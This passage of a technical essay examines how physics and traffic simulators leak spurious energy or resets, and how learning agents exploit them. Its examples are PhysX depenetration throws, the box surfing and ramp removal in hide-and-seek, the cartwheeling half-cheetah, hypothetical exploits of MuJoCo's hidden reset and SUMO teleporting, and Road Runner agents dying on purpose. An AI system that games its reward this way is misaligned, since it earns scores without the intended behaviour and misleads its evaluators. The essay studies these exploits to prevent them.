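| PhysX, depenetration limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant (20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

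Making the can heavier hardly changed how often PhysX threw it, as expected if the solver sets a target speed rather than a force. Raising the position iterations from 10 to 32 and the velocity iterations from 1 to 8 nearly doubled the exit speed. This doesn't necessarily contradict NVIDIA's advice, because the test changed both settings together and so doesn't show what extra velocity iterations would do alone.

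MuJoCo's advantage shrank when the researchers stiffened its contacts by shortening their time constant to two time steps, the minimum MuJoCo normally allows. Bullet, a third engine, pushed the can out of a 20-millimetre overlap at about 1 metre per second with its default error-reduction factor and at about 10 metres per second with the factor raised to 0.8.

In PhysX, the response also depended sharply on the depth of the overlap. With RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed was 0.13 metres per second for overlaps of less than 10 millimetres and 9.4 metres per second for deeper ones. So for shallow overlaps, PhysX's two kinds of iteration mostly work as intended, moving the can without leaving it much speed.

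### Effects on the benchmark scores

LingBot-VA failed 44 times on the five RoboTwin tasks that involve putting things into thin-walled containers or stacking bowls, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. Zhou and colleagues first estimated the effect by replaying the same commands while limiting only the thrown object's depenetration speed to 1 metre per second, and only for 0.3 seconds around the artifact. In the replays, 21 of the 40 failures became successes.

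But 19 of the policy's successes also contained an artifact, and 10 of those failed on replay. Most of the 19 came from the can task, where a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket. As a control, the team applied the same brief limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed, so the throw probably rescued at least some of the 10. Overall, the policy's success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%.

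The researchers then ran new episodes in the repaired engine, the copy with the smaller threshold. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to none. Of the 83 starting scenes common to both sets of runs, 8 succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one. Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in nine. A larger run with a second policy, HyVLA, gives stronger evidence. Its successes rose from 179 to 196 of 200, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 30 to none. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference to LingBot-VA, which succeeded 719 times out of 780 with the repair and 721 without it.

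The repair also seemed to make the benchmark more realistic. The team tested five models on a real two-armed robot, ten times on each of three similar tasks. HyVLA came fourth on the robot but first in the released simulator. The repaired simulator's ranking matched the robot's except for a tie for first place, and the rank correlation between simulation and reality rose from 0.40 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement).

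The match between the simulated and real rankings is encouraging but fragile. The top four models scored 24, 23, 21 and 20 out of 30 on the robot, so one or two trials could reorder them. Including HyVLA's 200 additional simulated episodes raises its success rate in the repaired engine from 94% to 96.7%, which moves it from fourth to third in the simulated ranking and breaks the match. On RoboDojo, Zhou and colleagues compared eight models with published results from real robots. Removing the episodes with artifacts left the order of the models unchanged and the correlation at 0.81. They conclude that artifacts don't explain the difference between simulation and reality on RoboDojo.

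### The remedy is another clamp

A depenetration limit clamps the speed at which a collision correction separates objects, and it affects ordinary contacts too. With the 1-metre-per-second limit on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA improved on the can task, from 67 to 81 successes out of 90, and succeeded every time at stacking bowls. But on Place Object Basket its success rate fell from 90% to 50%, each measured over only 20 episodes. HyVLA had a similar drop on the same task, from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A plausible reason is that the limit also slows the correction between the gripper and the object it holds, which the policies' learned grip may depend on.

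The limit doesn't cap the object's final speed exactly either. On RoboDojo, a test tube that already had a limit of 3 metres per second left its rack at 4.31. Lowering the limit to 1 reduced this speed to 1.88, and lowering it to 0.3 reduced it to 0.62.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a state clamp in the strict sense, capping the object's speed at 2 metres per second after every step. Applied from the start of the replay, the cap turned 14 of 21 can failures with an artifact into successes, but none of 12 failures at stacking three bowls. The depenetration limit, also applied from the start, rescued 19 of the can failures and 8 of the bowl failures. The speed cap probably did worse because it acts only after the solver has pushed the object too hard, and a bowl moving at 2 metres per second can still leave the stack. Repairing the collision detector worked better than either clamp because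 it removed the false overlap, but it would not help with the two cubes, whose overlap was real.

### What an agent could gain

None of these policies appears to have learned to exploit the artifact. SimuGuard tested finished policies that were no longer learning, and the artifacts caused more failures than successes. They also hurt the scripted demonstrations. On the can task, RoboTwin had skipped 22 starting scenes because its own demonstration failed there, and 16 of those demonstrations contained an artifact. The study shows that collision correction can release large amounts of energy in simulators that researchers use, but it doesn't show an agent learning to collect that energy. Some simulated creatures did learn to use collisions, but through evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning.

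A learning agent's gain would depend on its reward. Suppose a 1-kilogram jumping robot, treated as a single block, earns reward for height. Its motor pushes with 50 newtons and drives its foot 20 millimetres into the floor, doing 1 joule of work, which is enough to raise the robot 10 centimetres. If the simulator removes the overlap in one 4-millisecond step, the robot leaves at 5 metres per second with 12.5 joules and rises about 1.3 metres. The best policy is then to get the foot as deep into the floor as possible. A heavy body above a light foot might help, since the solver handled that kind of mass difference poorly when the heavy cube landed on the light one.

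With a depenetration limit of 1 metre per second, the same trick raises the robot only 5 centimetres, which is less than an ordinary jump. A limit of 0.1 metres per second reduces this to half a millimetre. In this simple model, repeating the trick doesn't build up speed, because the solver has a target separating speed and adds nothing to a body that is already separating faster.

An agent rewarded for running speed would find the correction harder to exploit, since it acts along the contact normal, which points straight up on level ground. The agent would need a wall, a slope or another object to push off from. If it made two of its own limbs overlap, the correction would push them in opposite directions without moving its centre of mass. The agent could still gain speed indirectly, for example by using the correction to swing a leg faster and then pushing against the ground with it. If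 the reward were based on the speed of a hand or a foot instead of the whole body, overlapping limbs would be enough.

It is less certain that training would find such tricks. Exit speed jumps at an overlap of about 10 millimetres, so an agent making shallower overlaps would see almost no benefit from slightly deeper ones and would have to cross that depth by chance. But LingBot-VA ran into artifacts by accident in 37 of 90 episodes of the can task. An agent rewarded for the can's height would get a very large reward early in training if it handled the can similarly, and one lucky throw could be enough for it to learn the trick.

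RoboTwin's actual objective is to keep the can in the basket, so an agent trained on it with reinforcement learning would usually lose reward when the can flew out. The agent might learn to avoid the positions that trigger the false contact, and could end up placing cans in an odd but reliable way that makes sense only in PhysX 5.3.1. This policy would be as adapted to the simulator's error as one that jumps by sinking its foot into the floor.

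## Which documented exploits rest on clamps and corrections?

Very few of the well-known simulator exploits depend on a state clamp. Of the 14 cases in the table below, none clearly depends on a velocity cap or a position bound. Two clearly depend on collision correction, and three more may. In most of the others, the gain came from a numerical error, an odd or missing rule in the simulated physics, or a reward for the wrong behavior.

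Most of the older cases come from evolutionary search, partly because Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered anecdotes for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* through the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. They received 90 and published 32. The contributors, including Karl Sims, Nick Cheney and Robert Feldt, became co-authors, so the accounts of their work are first-hand. But they are recollections, in Sims's case of work published 24 years earlier, and the organisers chose the most striking ones. The collection therefore can't show how often such cases occur.

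The other main collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is a public spreadsheet that anyone can submit cases to. It includes reinforcement learning but gives each case only a line or two. It credits Lehman and colleagues for many of its evolutionary cases, so appearing in both collections does not independently confirm a case.

| Case | Search method | Simulator rule involved | What produced the gain | Evidence |
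|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpers that strike two of their own corners together | Evolution | Collision response between body parts | Collision correction | Participant's recollection |
| Small soft robots that vibrate across the floor | Evolution | Floor contact, with a step length that depends on body size | Collision correction | Participant's recollection, with still images |
| Walker that slides on overlapping legs | Evolution | Contact between the legs | Probably collision correction | Video with a one-line summary |
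| Creature that escapes through the ceiling | Evolution | Not identified | Possibly collision correction | Video with a short summary |
| Hiders that force ramps out of the arena | Reinforcement learning | Contact forces | Probably collision correction | One line by the developers |
| Game robots that walk up walls | Evolution | Not identified | Game-engine bug | Participants' recollection |
| Swimmers that twitch | Evolution | Integration method | Numerical error | Participant's recollection |
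| Aircraft brake with zero recorded force | Evolution | Number format | Numerical error | Participant's recollection |
| Half-cheetah that turns cartwheels | Reinforcement learning | None identified | Reward for speed, followed by numerical failure | Paper and blog post |
| Seekers that surf on boxes | Reinforcement learning | Movement force that needs no footing | Odd rule | Paper with measurements |
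| Carbon atoms all in one place | Evolution | Energy formula | Missing rule | Participant's recollection |
| Tall creatures that topple instead of running or jumping | Evolution | None | Misdescribed reward | Participants' recollections, with videos |
| Learning to Run contest | Mostly reinforcement learning | Soft joint limits | No exploit of the limits shown | Organisers' paper |
| Drawers that bounce back | Policies trained in advance | Joint forces and damping | No learned exploit shown | Master's thesis |

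### Free energy from collisions

Sims built his creatures from rigid blocks connected by joints, and small networks of computing elements drove the joints. His program evolved the bodies and the networks together. In the runs that selected for jumping, some creatures exploited a bug in the code that detected and handled collisions. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature that brought the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way shot into the air.

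*Specification Gaming Examples* describes this as creatures "clapping body parts together" and omits the detail about the corners. That detail may matter because two corners that meet have no obvious contact normal, unlike a flat face, so the program has to choose a direction for the push and can easily choose badly.

The account also doesn't explain how the creature rose, since equal and opposite pushes between two parts can't lift the whole creature. Either Sims's code pushed the parts unequally, or it drove one of them into the ground and the ground pushed the creature upwards. Some retellings describe creatures hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs and attribute the exploit to faulty conservation of momentum. That would fit the first explanation, though it may be a different bug.

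Sims patched the error. His finished simulator shortened the time step when necessary to keep new overlaps below a set tolerance, which limits how much energy a correction can release. It also ran a short simulation to push apart any body parts that overlapped at birth, and it discarded creatures whose parts stayed overlapped. It isn't clear whether either measure was the patch. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for his film of the creatures, has a reel of outtakes in which they cheat in unexpected ways, and the reel may show this exploit.

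The soft robots that Cheney and his colleagues evolved are a clearer example, because the published account fully explains how the simulator's rule led to the movement. The robots were made of soft cells. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step according to the number of cells. It treated large bodies as less stable, so it used shorter time steps for them than for small bodies.

Evolution then reduced the robots to a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the program detected a collision, and the engine then pushed them back up. The robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Because a longer step allows a deeper overlap, a smaller body could gain more energy from each correction.

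An upward push doesn't by itself carry a robot forwards, and Lehman and colleagues don't explain how the vibration did so. Friction could move the robot if its body leans the same way each time it lands, much as it moves toys on vibrating bristles across a table. The researchers added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the formula for the time step. The damping would drain energy that the correction had already released, while the other two changes made deep overlaps less likely. The account includes still images of a vibrating robot, but no speeds or count of the runs that produced one.

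Three other evolutionary cases look similar but have weaker evidence. One appears in a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet, where a walking figure in the two-dimensional physics engine Box2D pushes one leg into the other and slides along the ground. The spreadsheet lists "phantom forces" as the cause. The correction between the legs could have dragged a foot along the ground, and friction would then have moved the whole figure.

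In a 2015 video by Jesús Higueras, a genetic algorithm had to make a creature stick to the ceiling, and the score was the creature's average height during the run. According to the spreadsheet, the creature snapped out of bounds because of a bug in the physics engine. Collision correction could explain this. If an engine removes overlaps by the shortest route, it will push a body that is more than halfway through a ceiling out at the top, where the creature would still score for height. But this is a guess, because the summary doesn't identify the engine or the bug.

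The third comes from NERO, a video game in which players train robot soldiers that evolve during play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, which the NERO team worked around. They don't describe the bug, so it could be in the contact handling or elsewhere.

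Only one of these collision cases comes from reinforcement learning. In 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Seekers used the ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters. To stop them, some hiders learned to "abuse the contact physics and remove ramps from the play area", according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*. Seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

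OpenAI's wording suggests collision correction, and MuJoCo's soft contacts make this explanation plausible because a hard enough push can press one object partly into another. But the description doesn't include the depth of overlap, speed or frequency, so it is good evidence that trained agents exploited contact physics but weak evidence of the mechanism they used.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the project, lists six stages of strategy. In one of them, the hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. This breaks no physics, but a short retelling can easily confuse it with the exploit of forcing ramps out of the play area. The paper also describes a penalty of 10 points for agents that go too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, compared with the 1 point at stake in each time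 step. According to OpenAI's description of the surprises, without such a penalty hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. As the paper states it, the penalty applies to agents, so a hider that stayed inside while forcing a ramp out would not be penalized.

### Errors in the arithmetic

Sims's swimmers exploited a different weakness, integration error. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used simple Euler integration, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures gained energy by rapidly twitching small body parts, and swam at unrealistic speeds.

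A part that swings on a spring shows why twitching pays. If the part swings at ω radians per second and the time step is h, the simplest Euler method changes its energy E in each step to

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E.

The energy always grows, and it grows faster when the part swings faster. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a part that swings once a second has about 1.5 times its starting energy after one second, while a part that swings five times a second has about 12,000 times its starting energy. Water resistance and the creature's own muscles would change these figures, but faster movement would still have the advantage. MuJoCo's semi-implicit method avoids this steady growth if the step is short enough.

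This case is a numerical error rather than a clamp exploit, because nothing overwrites the state. Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its error and adjusts its step size accordingly.

Feldt's case depended on how a computer stores numbers. In 1997 he evolved programs to control the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the pressure on the drums to slow the aircraft quickly but gently. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected a long search.

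He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs created forces too large for the computer to store, and these sometimes rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the program received a perfect score even though the forces would have been enormous in reality.

Rolling over is almost the opposite of clamping. A 16-bit counter holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. If a calculation produces 65,536, a counter that rolls over stores 0, whereas one with a clamp stores 65,535. A clamp would have prevented this exploit, because the program would have recorded a very large force and given the landing a terrible score.

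The exact fault is unclear. Lehman and colleagues call it a floating-point overflow, but in the usual floating-point format a number that is too large becomes infinity, not zero. Rolling over is typical of whole-number formats, so the program may have converted the force to a whole number. Lehman and colleagues don't describe a repair, but they report that the experience gave Feldt ideas about using evolution to find software bugs, which helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

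The half-cheetah is the best-known recent case, and it is often attributed to overflow. It is a two-legged runner in MuJoCo, much like the Control Suite's Cheetah, but its reward for forward speed has no upper limit. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) uses an agent that learns to predict the simulator. The agent tests many action sequences against its predictions, carries out the start of the most promising one in MuJoCo, and then plans again.

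Zhang and colleagues used several automatic methods to choose the agent's settings, including how far ahead it plans. One of these methods is evolutionary, so even this reinforcement-learning case involved some evolutionary search. The method replaces the worst fifth of a population of agents with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' settings.

On the half-cheetah task, the tuned agents scored far better than agents with settings chosen by an expert, and they eventually made MuJoCo fail. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a blog post by some of the same researchers (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), explains that the agent learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel. It chained cartwheels to build up much more speed than it could by running, until MuJoCo issued a warning that an acceleration had become infinite,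 undefined or huge.

In the paper, the researchers blame a MuJoCo bug that caused numerical overflow, while in the blog post they say that the cheetah became too fast for the simulator. In both explanations, the overflow results from the behaviour, and the researchers don't say in either that it raised the score. The warning quoted in the blog post came 40.42 seconds into the simulation. An episode in the standard version of the task has 1,000 steps and lasts 50 seconds, so if that warning is typical, the cheetah had been collecting reward for most of the episode before anything went wrong.

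The main cause of the exploit was therefore the reward function, which rewarded speed whether or not the agent ran. The Control Suite's ceiling would have removed the incentive to go so fast. Collision correction may have contributed, because a cartwheel has many hard landings, but Lambert and colleagues don't report whether the landings returned more energy than went into them. The result also depended on luck and tuning, as Zhang and colleagues found that the best settings didn't carry over to other tasks, or even to new runs of the same one.

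### Odd rules and misdescribed rewards

Box surfing, the most famous of the hide-and-seek tricks, needs no simulator error. A seeker climbs a locked ramp, steps onto a box, grabs it and rides it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent moves by applying a force to itself, which the simulator allows whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so the box moves with the agent.

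A person who stands on a box and pulls at it goes nowhere, because their feet push the box as hard as their hands pull it. The simulated seeker, however, gains momentum that no other object loses. Surfing therefore fails to conserve momentum, as do the clamps that delete it, but the force is part of the physics f that the designers programmed, not a correction P.

The evidence is much better for surfing than for the stolen ramps. Across three training runs, Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes moved and how many the agents locked. The hiders built their first shelters after about 25 million episodes. The seekers learned to use ramps after another 75 million, and the hiders started locking ramps away 10 million episodes later. The researchers expected the contest to end there. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to surf, and the boxes moved slightly farther.

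Hiders countered surfing by learning to lock every box before building a shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Small teams often ran out of time to lock every box, so the defence was only partial. Requiring agents to have their feet on the ground to push would have stopped surfing.

William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms used a model with no correction to stop atoms from overlapping. Punch and a group of physicists ran an evolutionary search for new molecules like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon, and scored the results with the physicists' formula for the forces between atoms. Lehman and colleagues report that the search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the formula gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the formula to forbid this, but the next search found another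 impossible arrangement. They then ended the collaboration.

In other cases the physics was sound and only the reward was flawed. Sims first scored his walking creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tower 10 metres tall moves its centre about 5 metres sideways by toppling, which averages half a metre per second with no muscle effort. Some creatures added a somersault to go further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so any energy from its starting posture was already gone.

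Peter Krcah had similar trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, so some scored well just by being tall. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off and turned upside down, lifting its foot high into the air. It scored nearly ten times as well as earlier jumpers. A real pole with a heavy top would also fall over, so no improvement to the simulator could have removed the exploit.

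### A joint limit with a price

The designers of the Learning to Run challenge, a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), tried to deal with the problem in advance. Participants had to make a simulated human lower body with 18 muscles travel as far as possible in 10 seconds. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty et al., 2018) explains that ligaments at the hip, knee and ankle limited joint movement. The simulator, OpenSim, modelled each ligament as a spring that engages only at large angles and becomes stiffer as the joint bends further.

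These are soft limits, much like those of a real joint. A real runner who repeatedly bounced off stretched ligaments would risk injury, however, while a simulated one would not. The organisers therefore put a price on it:

reward(T) = X(T) − λ ∫₀ᵀ √L(t) dt,

where X(T) is the distance in metres that the pelvis has travelled by time T, L(t) is the sum of the squares of the ligament forces, and λ is 10⁻⁷. An episode ended after 10 seconds, or earlier if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres.

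Kidziński and colleagues report that an initial mistake made λ much smaller than they had intended. If the ligaments together had produced 10,000 newtons throughout the run, slightly more than the roughly 9,600 newtons the model's strongest muscle can produce, the penalty would have been 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 × 10 = 0.01, equivalent to 1 centimetre of distance. A penalty of one metre would have required a million newtons for the full 10 seconds. The highest score in the contest was 45.97, so the penalty can hardly have affected anyone's ranking.

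This doesn't mean that the winners relied on their ligaments to run. The organisers compared the better entries with 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated runners swung their hips through a wider range than the people did, landed with their knees too bent, and bent their knees most at about 80% of each stride, compared with 65% for the people. The organisers suggest that the hips swung more widely because the model could move only in a flat plane. They don't attribute any of these differences to the ligaments.

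*Specification Gaming Examples* lists the contest for its unusual gaits, such as hopping and diving, and doesn't mention ligaments either. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes eight entries based on deep reinforcement learning, many of which added the team's own rewards to the official one. This is another complication, because a team could have penalised overbent joints more heavily than the organisers did, or not at all.

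The contest's scoring guarded against one kind of simulator exploit. OpenSim was slow, so some participants lowered its accuracy to speed up training, which could have led their agents to depend on errors that the full simulator doesn't make. But the organisers scored every entry on their own copy of the simulator, which accepted only the 18 muscle signals from participants. An agent that relied on those errors would have lost its advantage there.

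### Drawers that bounce back

Joint limits come up again in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania master's thesis on household objects with moving parts, such as cabinets, laptops and suitcases. Libraries of 3D models usually describe the shapes of these parts and how they connect, but not their mass, friction or damping. Somebody has to supply those numbers, and bad ones make the objects behave strangely.

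Pham compared several ways of choosing the numbers, including choosing them by hand, using existing automatic methods, and using a new method that tests its choices in a simulator. In one comparison, a robot had to close a cabinet drawer. With the numbers chosen by people, the drawer resisted and did not close fully. With those from two automatic methods, it closed but then oscillated, which Pham attributes to excessive restoring forces or badly chosen damping. With the new method, it closed and stayed shut.

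The rebound is spurious because a real drawer would stay closed. But the robot's policy was trained before it was tested on these drawers, so the comparison doesn't show an agent learning to exploit them. Pham also trained policies by reinforcement learning, using the same procedure for each version of the objects, and reports that object quality affected the policies' performance.

An agent that trained on such a drawer might learn to keep pushing after the drawer had closed. On a real drawer, this would still work but waste effort. A careless reward could also let the agent exploit the rebound. Suppose the agent earns a point for every centimetre the drawer moves inwards and loses nothing when it moves out. If the drawer bounces back 2 centimetres every second, the agent can earn 2 points a second until the episode ends by closing it again and again. Rewarding only the net movement would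 prevent this, just as rewarding the actual change in charge did for the battery.

In the same thesis, the lid of a simulated suitcase slammed shut as soon as the simulation started when it used the numbers from one of the automatic methods. An agent rewarded for a closed suitcase would earn its reward even more easily here, because it wouldn't have to move. It could then also do nothing when given a real suitcase to close.

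## What happens when the simulator resets or relocates things?

A reset replaces the entire simulator state at once, whereas a speed cap or a position bound changes only part of it. A reset can therefore undo a fall or any other failure that the agent would otherwise have to recover from. Ending the episode also ends the rewards, so the agent benefits mostly when the episode continues after the reset and it can keep collecting rewards from a better position.

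### MuJoCo's automatic reset

*Simulation*, the chapter of MuJoCo's manual on running a model, gives the code for one time step. The engine checks all positions and velocities, computes the accelerations and checks those, then integrates. If a check finds a value that is invalid or too large, the engine resets the simulation and carries on. An invalid value is typically a NaN ("not a number"), which results from an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. The cartwheeling half-cheetah set off a warning about an acceleration, which matches the second check.

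The reset returns every joint to the model's reference pose and sets the velocities, clock and control inputs to zero, which erases all momentum and any motor command the agent has just sent.

A training program that doesn't check for resets receives an observation of a robot at rest in its reference pose. The pose is a small clue that a reset has happened, because the automatic reset restores the reference pose exactly, whereas Gymnasium starts its MuJoCo tasks from a fixed state plus random noise. The clock is a better clue, because it jumps back to zero. According to a copy of MuJoCo's changelog kept by Safety CLI, the engine's tool for running batches of simulations now returns the full state, including the time, so that users can detect divergence.

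Recent versions of MuJoCo have a flag, autoreset, that switches the reset off. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* for version 3.2.0 doesn't list it, but a programmer can also avoid the reset by calling the function that computes the accelerations, which makes no checks, and then calling the integrator. Without the reset, the invalid number stays in the simulation, and the training program has to catch it because a single NaN in a reward can spread to every parameter of the policy.

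### What a hidden reset is worth

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step that it stands and 0 for each step that it lies on the floor, and its reference pose is standing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before it, so standing forever is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A fallen robot that can't get up earns no further reward. If it thrashes violently enough to make the simulation numerically unstable, MuJoCo resets it to a standing position, from which it can earn a return of up to 100. If the thrashing takes 50 steps, discounting reduces that maximum to about 61. A robot that can stand up properly in fewer steps than it takes to trigger a reset earns more by standing up.

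The robot doesn't need to balance well either. Suppose it always falls after 50 steps and then needs 10 steps to cause a numerical failure. It earns about 40 points in the first 50 steps. With a hidden reset after every fall, the total rises to about 87, so the incentive to improve its balance is much weaker.

Many learning methods would pick up this gain quickly because of bootstrapping. They keep an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward to expect from each state, and after every step they move the estimate for the old state s towards

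y = r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward and s′ is the new state. In a hidden reset, r is 0 and s′ is the standing pose, so y can be as high as 99. The learning rule gives a crash of the simulator the same credit as a perfect recovery.

The way the reward is calculated can prevent this. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), a MuJoCo study of how training rules affect which robot bodies look best, calculates forward speed from the change in position during each step. If a runner's reward at each 0.05-second step is its speed in metres per second, then after 100 steps at 4 metres per second it has earned 400 points and covered 20 metres. A hidden reset would move it back 20 metres in one step, for a reward of −20/0.05 = −400. Ignoring discounting, this cancels everything it had earned. If the program instead read the speed from the engine's velocity variable, the runner would keep its 400 points.

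No published study seems to describe an agent that learned to crash MuJoCo to trigger the reset, so this exploit remains hypothetical. The half-cheetah's numerical failure was only a by-product of its speed. In many tasks, the agent never gets the opportunity because the episode ends when the robot falls. The opportunity is more likely in tasks that leave a fallen robot on the floor, such as learning to stand up, and only if the reference pose earns reward.

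### Vehicles that vanish from traffic jams

Traffic simulators can relocate one vehicle without changing the rest of the state. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) does this when the first vehicle at a junction has stayed below 0.1 metres per second for more than 300 seconds. It treats the vehicle as gridlocked and moves it to the next free stretch of road on its route. SUMO's developers call this teleporting.

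If there is no room, SUMO moves the vehicle to a buffer outside the road network. It then advances the vehicle's recorded position along its route at the average speed of each road, and keeps trying to put it back. A vehicle can reach the end of its route this way without driving again. SUMO also teleports vehicles after collisions. Its traffic model normally prevents collisions, but if a bug or a badly built network causes one, the rear vehicle by default jumps to the next road immediately.

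Researchers often train traffic-light controllers in SUMO. *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (2021), for example, uses a reward aimed at reducing global waiting times for two neighbouring junctions. A controller trained with this kind of reward could learn to let the simulator clear its queues.

Suppose a car arrives on a side road every 300 seconds, starting at the beginning of the hour. Each green light for the side road makes 25 cars on the main road wait 20 seconds each, or 500 vehicle-seconds in total.

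| What the controller does | Waiting in the first hour (vehicle-seconds) |
|---|---|
| Gives each side-road car a green light on arrival | 6,000 |
| Lets the side-road cars through in pairs | 4,800 |
| Keeps the side road red, with teleporting | 3,600 |
| Keeps the side road red, without teleporting | 23,400 |

If the simulator teleports each car out of the queue after a 300-second wait, the best of these choices is never to give the side road a green light. On a real road, the same policy would leave those cars stuck at the light.

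A traffic-light controller could similarly gain reward from gridlock. *Reinforcement Learning Agent under Partial Observability for Traffic Light Control* (Horsuwan and Aswakul, 2019) trains a controller for a junction in Bangkok where rush-hour queues back up around a closed loop of roads until nothing moves. Traffic police have to clear these jams by hand, but with SUMO's default settings, the simulator starts removing cars after five minutes. A score that counts only vehicles visible on the road improves with each car removed. The Bangkok study's reward is less vulnerable to this. It adds the vehicles that pass sensors in the road and subtracts a penalty for crowded lanes, so a teleported car reduces the penalty but doesn't add to the count. Some designers also penalize the controller for each teleport.

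SUMO's developers offer rules of thumb for how much teleporting to accept. In *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), a thread on the project's mailing list, the developer Jakob Erdmann writes that he knows of no studies on the question, and that his team tolerates teleports in large simulations if they affect less than 0.1% of traffic. In another thread, *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, he writes that the team accepted up to 1 vehicle in 250 for a simulation of Berlin. He recommends checking a sample of teleports to see whether they come from plausible jams or modelling errors, and he calls it an excellent sign if changing the 300-second threshold has little effect on the results. In *Grid Deadlock* (2018), he adds that the threshold shouldn't be shorter than the longest traffic-light cycle, because drivers can expect to wait that long.

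These limits are less reassuring for a learned controller. In a network carrying 20,000 vehicles an hour, the 12 cars that vanish each hour in the illustration would be only 0.06% of the traffic, yet the controller's whole policy at that junction depends on their vanishing. Varying the threshold is a better test. With teleporting off, the penalty for the permanent red light rises from 3,600 to 23,400, an increase that is easy to notice.

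No study seems to report a learned controller that gained from teleporting. The closest account is a SUMO user's complaint, *Issue of Vehicles Stopping at Intersections*. The user reports that traffic in a simulation of Ingolstadt flowed normally until he applied reinforcement learning to the signals, and that vehicles then stood still at certain junctions despite having a green light. A developer replied in 2024 that vehicles may stop at green while other traffic still blocks the junction. This suggests that learned controllers can cause the kind of blockage that leads to teleporting, but not that they benefit from it.

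### Resets that end the episode

In most training tasks, the program signals to the learning method that a reset has ended the episode, and any later reward belongs to a new episode. The target for the last step is then y = r, with nothing added for the state after the reset. For the fallen robot, the target is 0 instead of 99, so the robot gains nothing by crashing the simulator.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) lists the conditions that end an episode in several MuJoCo tasks from Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. For the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d, the episode ends if the robot's height or angle leaves a set range or if any number in the state is not finite. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals such as a rat and a fruit fly to imitate recorded movements, ends the episode if the state contains a NaN or the animal strays too far from the recording.

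However, a check for invalid numbers can come too late. If ordinary MuJoCo has already reset the state during the step, the check in a task like Ant will pass because the numbers are finite and the posture is healthy, and the episode will continue. To detect the reset, the program also has to check the simulation time or MuJoCo's warnings.

Ending the episode can also create an incentive. If the agent loses a point at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, an endless future is worth −100, so the best policy may be to fall over and end the episode as soon as possible.

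The best-known case of an agent benefiting from a reset comes from the Atari game Road Runner. The player controls a bird that earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to get killed on purpose. If the bird dies at a precise moment, it repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more than on the second, which takes a long time to master.

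This behaviour is well established in reinforcement learning, since Saunders and colleagues saw it in their own agents and credit its discovery to earlier work. The agent exploited an ordinary rule of the game rather than a physics engine failure. When it lost a life, the game moved it back but let it keep its score. In that respect, dying works like a hidden reset, because the agent's state changes while it continues to collect rewards.

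In another game, Space Invaders, the same researchers treated each lost life as the end of the episode for learning, although the game continued. Under that rule, a Road Runner agent would get no credit for points scored after its death.

### Time limits

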